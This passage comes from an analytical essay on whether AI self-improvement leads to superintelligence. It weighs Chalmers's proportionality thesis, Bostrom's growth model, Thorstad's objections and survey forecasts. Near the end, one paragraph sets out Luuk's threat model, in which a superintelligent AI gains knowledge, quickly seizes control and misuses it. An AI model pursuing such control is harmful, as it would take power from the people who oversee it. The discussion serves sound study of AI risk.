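Chalmers supports premise 3 by describing a chain of machines, each of which designs a significantly more intelligent one. The chain reaches superintelligence only if the gains in intelligence don't shrink too much from one machine to the next. He therefore assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and calls this the proportionality thesis.

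Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers. If each later machine is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designers. At three months per generation, this takes about 12 years. But if each improvement is half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

McDermott also objected that a series of shrinking steps can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that the argument defines each step as having at least a fixed size. That answers the logical objection, but someone still has to show that real machines would keep taking steps of that size. Chalmers called this the key issue and was disappointed that none of the 26 published commentaries on the 2010 paper focused on it.

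A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks applied Good's argument to education. A superteacher would be someone whom we teach to be better at teaching than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, presumably because a 10% better teacher doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and human brains can learn only so much. AI design may not have these limits, but the form of Good's argument can't show that.

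The result also depends on how we measure intelligence. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version. He therefore gives a second version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and something we care about, such as scientific reasoning. If better programmers build AIs that are better still at programming, and good enough programmers can build good scientists, both abilities will explode. This version suits the uneven AI of 2026, although the link between the two abilities now needs defending.

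Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or the AIs themselves would decide not to build the next system. Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI now want their companies to stop training more powerful models.

Chalmers argues that even if intelligence can't go much beyond the human level, greater speed and numbers might come close to producing superintelligence. He imagines a being that does as much in one second as hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. If their work could not be split into more parallel parts, the being would have to run about 160 million times as fast. It would also have to do without the reactors and test explosions, which took time that thinking could not have saved.

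### The premise that worldwide spread adds

The three-stage picture can be written in the same form:

1. Developers will build human-level AI.
2. If they build it, there will be enough hardware to run a very large number of copies.
3. If that many copies can run, AI will spread until it fills the world's hardware, industry or work. (This is the premise that the stage of spread adds.)
4. If AI fills the world in this way, the AIs or their owners will amplify this population until it is superintelligent.
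5. So there will be superintelligence.

Chalmers's argument has no equivalent of premise 3, and the intelligence explosion it describes could take place inside one laboratory. Slow regulators, clumsy robots and a shortage of electricity can delay worldwide spread without affecting his conclusion. A defender of the three-stage picture has to argue that these obstacles can be overcome, as well as anything that might go wrong with amplification.

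The extra premise, that AI spreads across the world, makes premise 4 easier to believe because this spread would pay for more chips and experiments. It is therefore useful mainly if a laboratory's own feedback loop is too weak.

### Thorstad's five doubts

The most thorough philosophical criticism, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), concerns growth. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he denies that there is good reason to expect a long period of accelerating growth to follow, leaving AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Many versions of the hypothesis involve hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

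Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

1. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. It isn't enough to show that such growth is possible.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
3. One bottleneck is enough to slow growth, even if everything else speeds up.
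4. Physics and resources set limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear improvement.

Thorstad stresses that the argument depends on the growth lasting. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a famous 1960 model projected it would reach infinity by 2026, but it is now about eight billion. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad and agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, since growth in nature usually slows long before it reaches infinity. But they say that nobody knows when automated AI research would slow down.

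A reader of *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a forum post about the paper, asked why an explosion would have to last more than a few days. A defender of the paper answered that a short burst would resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a complete break in history. Whether a short burst would be such a break depends on how far it goes. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. METR's time horizons double every 3.6 months, and at that rate they would grow a thousandfold in three years. A time horizon isn't a measure of intelligence, but the comparison shows how fast ordinary exponential growth can be.

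### How the doubts have held up

The argument about bottlenecks has gained the most support since 2024. AI companies can't get enough chips, memory is scarce, and electricity may soon limit growth too. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, adds that checking each improvement may take more resources, and that progress over a few generations doesn't guarantee further progress.

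A simulation in Luuk (2026), *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, shows how slow tests can hold back even a perfect researcher. An agent searches for discoveries by testing one hypothesis at a time, and its intelligence determines how well it picks the next one. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, but needed 902 when each test took 100 times as long. This result follows largely from Luuk's assumption that intelligence can't shorten a test or replace it with a faster one. AI researchers may be able to do both.

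Later evidence gives less support to the argument from physical limits. Thorstad points to the slowing of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. But AI computing power has kept growing rapidly because companies have bought many more chips. They can't keep increasing their spending so fast, so Thorstad may still be right about the next decade. Chalmers also accepts that physics will stop the process eventually, so he and Thorstad disagree about how far AI can get first.

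Thorstad compares the search for ideas to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. AI researchers would face the same problem, but another reader of *Summary* points out that their output could grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Most estimates of r suggest this would happen in AI software.

One of Thorstad's own examples supports this reply. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to double the power of computer chips rose 18-fold. At one doubling every two years, chip power doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the last. Progress would have accelerated easily if each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, but it didn't, because better chips don't automatically produce chip engineers. With human-level AI, better chips could run more AI researchers, although new chip designs would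 still have to wait for factories.

The claim that intelligence grows slowly is the hardest to test, because the result depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. In chess, each extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad asks defenders of the argument to name a measure that rises exponentially and also matters for designing AI. METR's time horizon now meets the first requirement and partly meets the second, since many of its tasks involve software and machine learning.

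The same reader answers Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence by arguing that the world economy has accelerated over thousands of years, so further acceleration would continue an old pattern. This makes an intelligence explosion less strange, but population and economic growth have slowed since the 1960s, and the old pattern concerned whole societies rather than individual minds. METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before is the kind of evidence Thorstad asks for, but he would need far more of it.

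### His verdict on Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He argues that a fairly small difference in design ability let Turing invent the computer while the average person invented nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but couldn't have designed a computer, so the example doesn't link intelligence to design ability. Both objections seem right. The estimates of r are rough, but they are much better evidence than the Turing example.

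Bostrom's defence uses an equation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI. Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to add one unit of intelligence. If the AI does the work itself and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, I, recalcitrance determines the kind of growth:

| When intelligence doubles, adding one more unit becomes | Rate of improvement | Growth |
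|---|---|---|
| Twice as hard | Constant | Linear |
| No harder | Proportional to I | Exponential |
| Half as hard | Proportional to I² | Infinite at a fixed date |

Bostrom's fast model uses the last row. He justifies it by supposing that AI capability has doubled every 18 months with roughly constant human effort, in line with Moore's law and better software. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant, since chip research became 18 times harder, and that better hardware isn't the same as greater intelligence.

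The objection about effort is weaker than it seems. Each doubling took 14% more research than the one before but added twice as many transistors, so the research needed per extra transistor fell by over 40% with each doubling. That is close to Bostrom's "half as hard". The other objection is much stronger, because a chip with a million times as many transistors isn't a million times as intelligent.

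Thorstad finds Bostrom's remaining reasons either too modest or too vague. Better hardware, more training data and improvements to simulated brains are all plausible, but nothing shows that the gains would be large enough or last long enough. The idea that one clever piece of programming might produce superintelligence restates the hope without supporting it. Since Bostrom wrote, more data and hardware have made AI far more capable than most people expected, but this progress has taken years and cost an enormous amount of money.

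Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible" in an earlier draft but "undersupported" in the published paper. The later word fits the evidence better, because showing that two philosophers didn't prove their case leaves open whether somebody else can.

Some defenders have since retreated to a smaller claim. *Rebooting the Singularity*, which Tom Davidson co-wrote, distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still cause dangerous changes quickly. Thorstad's doubts are much weaker against these claims, because a thousandfold improvement that then levels off doesn't require endless growth.

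### Multiplying the premises

A chain of premises is less likely to be true than its least likely premise. Suppose, for illustration, that the first two premises of the three-stage version each have a 90% chance of being true and the next two each have a 60% chance, assuming in each case that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 29%, even though each of the individual chances is above 50%.

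This is a useful check on detailed scenarios, which often feel more convincing as they get longer. But it can mislead in two ways.

Premises often hold or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is easy to improve. If it is, each of four premises has a 95% chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 45% chance. Each premise then has a 70% chance overall, and multiplying four of those gives 24%. The correct answer is the average of 0.95⁴ and 0.45⁴, which is 43%. To avoid this mistake, we have to estimate the chance of each premise assuming the earlier ones have come true, which is hard. Someone who struggles to imagine AI running most of the world's factories may let their doubt about premise 3 lower their estimate for premise 4.

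The other problem is that a chain gives the probability of only one route to superintelligence, and there may be several. Suppose that once many copies can run, there is a 30% chance that a laboratory reaches superintelligence before AI spreads. With the same numbers as before, that route has a probability of 0.81 × 0.3, or 24%, and the three-stage route now has a probability of 0.81 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 20%. On these numbers, superintelligence has a 45% chance overall, even though the three-stage picture is probably wrong.

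Luuk builds such alternatives into an argument about what happens after superintelligence exists. For a rapid catastrophe, the AI must have enough knowledge, quickly use it to gain control, and then quickly misuse that control. It could either have the knowledge from the start or acquire it quickly. If there is a 30% chance that it already knows enough, and a 40% chance that it learns quickly if it doesn't, the premise about knowledge has a 58% chance of being true.

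Critics can also make almost any claim look unlikely by dividing it into more steps. Five premises at 80% each give a combined probability of 33%, and ten give 11%. But splitting a premise shouldn't change the total, so if an 80% premise is split into two equally likely parts, each part should get about 89%.

### What AI researchers think

Thorstad's draft cites a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned people with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI. More than half gave a weakened form of the intelligence explosion argument a chance above 40% of being correct.

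Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey in 2023 of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They asked some respondents about the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, it will speed up technology, including AI itself. According to the argument, this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance (41–60%) that the argument was broadly correct.

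For another question, respondents assumed that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Most therefore took the feedback loop seriously but didn't expect a takeoff within two years. This starting point was also far beyond what most writers call human-level AI, since a machine that beats workers at every task is already superhuman.

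These answers are dated, since they come from 2023, when AI did very little AI research. The respondents knew a lot about AI at the time, but building AI doesn't make anyone good at forecasting it. They also weren't asked whether AI would first be widely used in workplaces around the world.

The 2026 forecasts come from much smaller groups, such as Lifland and colleagues and Chan and colleagues. Chan and colleagues calculate 17 months for a tenfold speedup, well within the five years in the survey question. These forecasters have seen much more relevant evidence than the 2023 respondents had. But people who already expect an intelligence explosion are more likely to spend their careers studying one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same answer from a random sample of researchers would be.
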